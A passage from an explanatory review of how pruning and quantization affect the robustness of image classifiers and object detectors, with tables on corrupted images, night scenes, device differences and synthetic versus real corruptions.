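In *Beyond Test Accuracy*, Schwaiger, Schwienbacher and Roscher (2022) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany compressed LeNet-5, SqueezeNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. They pruned up to 72.5% of the weights, quantized to 8 bits after training, or did both. They also tried 4-bit weights, but excluded the half of those networks that failed badly.

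Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but pruning changed up to 7.5% of predictions and shifted accuracy on individual categories by up to 15 points. If a network loses 1 point of accuracy while 7.5% of its predictions change, it can make new mistakes on up to 4.25% of images while correcting old ones on 3.25%. For traffic signs, the new mistakes may matter more than the change in average accuracy.

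Schwaiger and colleagues found no unusual effects from combining the two methods and no pattern in which categories were harmed. In an earlier thesis from the same project, *The Effects of Model Compression on the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Schwienbacher pruned and quantized networks iteratively and also found uneven effects across categories. "Robustness" in the thesis title refers to these effects. The Fraunhofer results therefore agree with the Google audit about clean images, but do not test da Silva's conclusion about corrupted ones.

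### Object detectors for driving

An object detector finds and names each object in a picture. Its usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or raises false alarms. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) pruned the detector Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded mostly in Germany. They pruned gradually during a training run of fixed length, so the pruned detectors had no more training than the unpruned ones.

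The table gives average mAP over five training runs, with corruptions at medium severity. "Augmented" detectors were trained on images with random colour changes, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise.

| Detector | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unpruned | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Ordinary, 30% of filters removed | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
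| Ordinary, 70% of filters removed | 0.330 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| Augmented, unpruned | 0.367 | 0.194 | 0.126 | 0.258 | 0.271 |
| Augmented, 70% of filters removed | 0.324 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.221 | 0.232 |
| Augmented, 95% of weights removed | 0.326 | 0.064 | 0.112 | 0.226 | 0.233 |

Pruning 30% of the filters from the ordinary detector left its score on clean images unchanged but lowered its scores on images with blur, weather and digital corruptions. Extra training cannot explain this loss of robustness.

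Cygert and Czyżewski concluded that pruning makes detectors much more sensitive to noise and only slightly more sensitive to blur. This holds for the augmented detectors, where removing 70% of the filters cut the score by 47% on noise and 10% on blur, compared with 12% on clean images. For the ordinary detectors, pruning more than halved the already low score on blur, while the score on noise could not fall because it was zero even before pruning.

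Augmentation mattered more than pruning. The detector trained with augmentation, even with 70% of its filters removed, outscored the unpruned detector trained without it on all four families of corruption, but scored lower on clean images. Its training included noise and blur but not fog, snow or JPEG compression. As in the MIT experiments with pruned classifiers, augmentation still helped when few weights remained.

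Quantized detectors show a similar weakness to noise. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector, converted to 8 bits after training. Mild Gaussian noise reduced mAP by 11.1% to 24.5% at full precision and by 12.5% to 29.4% at 8 bits, and the loss was larger at 8 bits for every size. Under blur, only the largest detector lost clearly more mAP at 8 bits than at full precision.

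The team also tried calibrating the quantizer on a mixture of clean and degraded images. This changed almost nothing for most detector sizes. For the largest detector, it reduced the loss under stronger noise from 34.7% to 28.1% but lowered clean mAP from 0.520 to 0.503. These results fit Cha's measurements on vision transformers, which suggested that clipping is not the main problem.

### Real cameras and devices

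Cygert and Czyżewski also trained detectors on daytime street scenes and tested them on real night-time scenes. Removing 70% of the filters lowered mAP from 0.468 to 0.431 by day and from 0.392 to 0.340 at night, a larger loss at night. With augmentation, the same pruning lowered mAP by 0.038 both by day and at night. Removing half the individual weights did not harm night-time performance, even without augmentation. These results suggest that heavy pruning can reduce robustness to real changes in lighting, and that augmentation can prevent the additional loss.

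Shen and colleagues also tested compression on photographs of office objects. They took a ResNet-50 trained on Amazon product pictures and pruned it to about half its size. Its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on other Amazon pictures, but by 15.5 on webcam pictures. The 8-bit version lost 2.9 points on Amazon pictures and 1.0 on webcam pictures. The webcam pictures also differ from product pictures in background and viewpoint, so image quality may account for only part of the pruned network's loss.

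The device can also change the result. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran the same classifier on several phones with nearly identical pictures. At least one phone gave a different answer for 14% to 17% of the images. Image compression formats and the phones' image processing accounted for much of the disagreement. To measure the effect of compressing a network, a developer should therefore run the original and compressed versions on the same phone.

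Performance on artificially corrupted images predicts performance on naturally degraded ones fairly well on average, but poorly for some conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested uncompressed networks that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on the 15 standard corruptions with their scores on photographs taken in bad weather and at night.

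| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Even the high correlations arise partly because some networks are more accurate in all conditions. That may be why Taori's team found a much weaker relationship after adjusting for accuracy on clean images. So a drop in accuracy on artificial fog after compression is a reason to test the network in real fog, but not a good estimate of how much accuracy it will lose there.

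*Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for detecting people with networks small enough for microcontrollers, has separate test sets for lighting and viewing distance. A developer could test a network on these sets before and after compression.

Improvements on artificial corruptions may not carry over to camera photographs either. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them under different room lighting and camera settings. Training an uncompressed ResNet-50 with AugMix and a second strong augmentation method raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the new photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. Another ResNet-50 trained with both methods did better on the photographs than an ordinary one, but it was also trained on a larger dataset. Adding real camera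 pictures to the training images helped more reliably. In a network without the extra augmentation, it raised accuracy on the photographs from 49.6% to 55.8%.

Camera settings made an even larger difference. EfficientNet-B0, a compact network with 5 million weights, classified 51.4% of the photographs correctly with automatic exposure and 83.8% with the best manual setting. A network with 632 million weights scored 79.1% with automatic exposure. Baek's team chose the best setting using the test photographs, so a real device would probably gain less. But a developer whose small network fails on dark or noisy pictures may recover more accuracy by adjusting the camera than by choosing a larger network.
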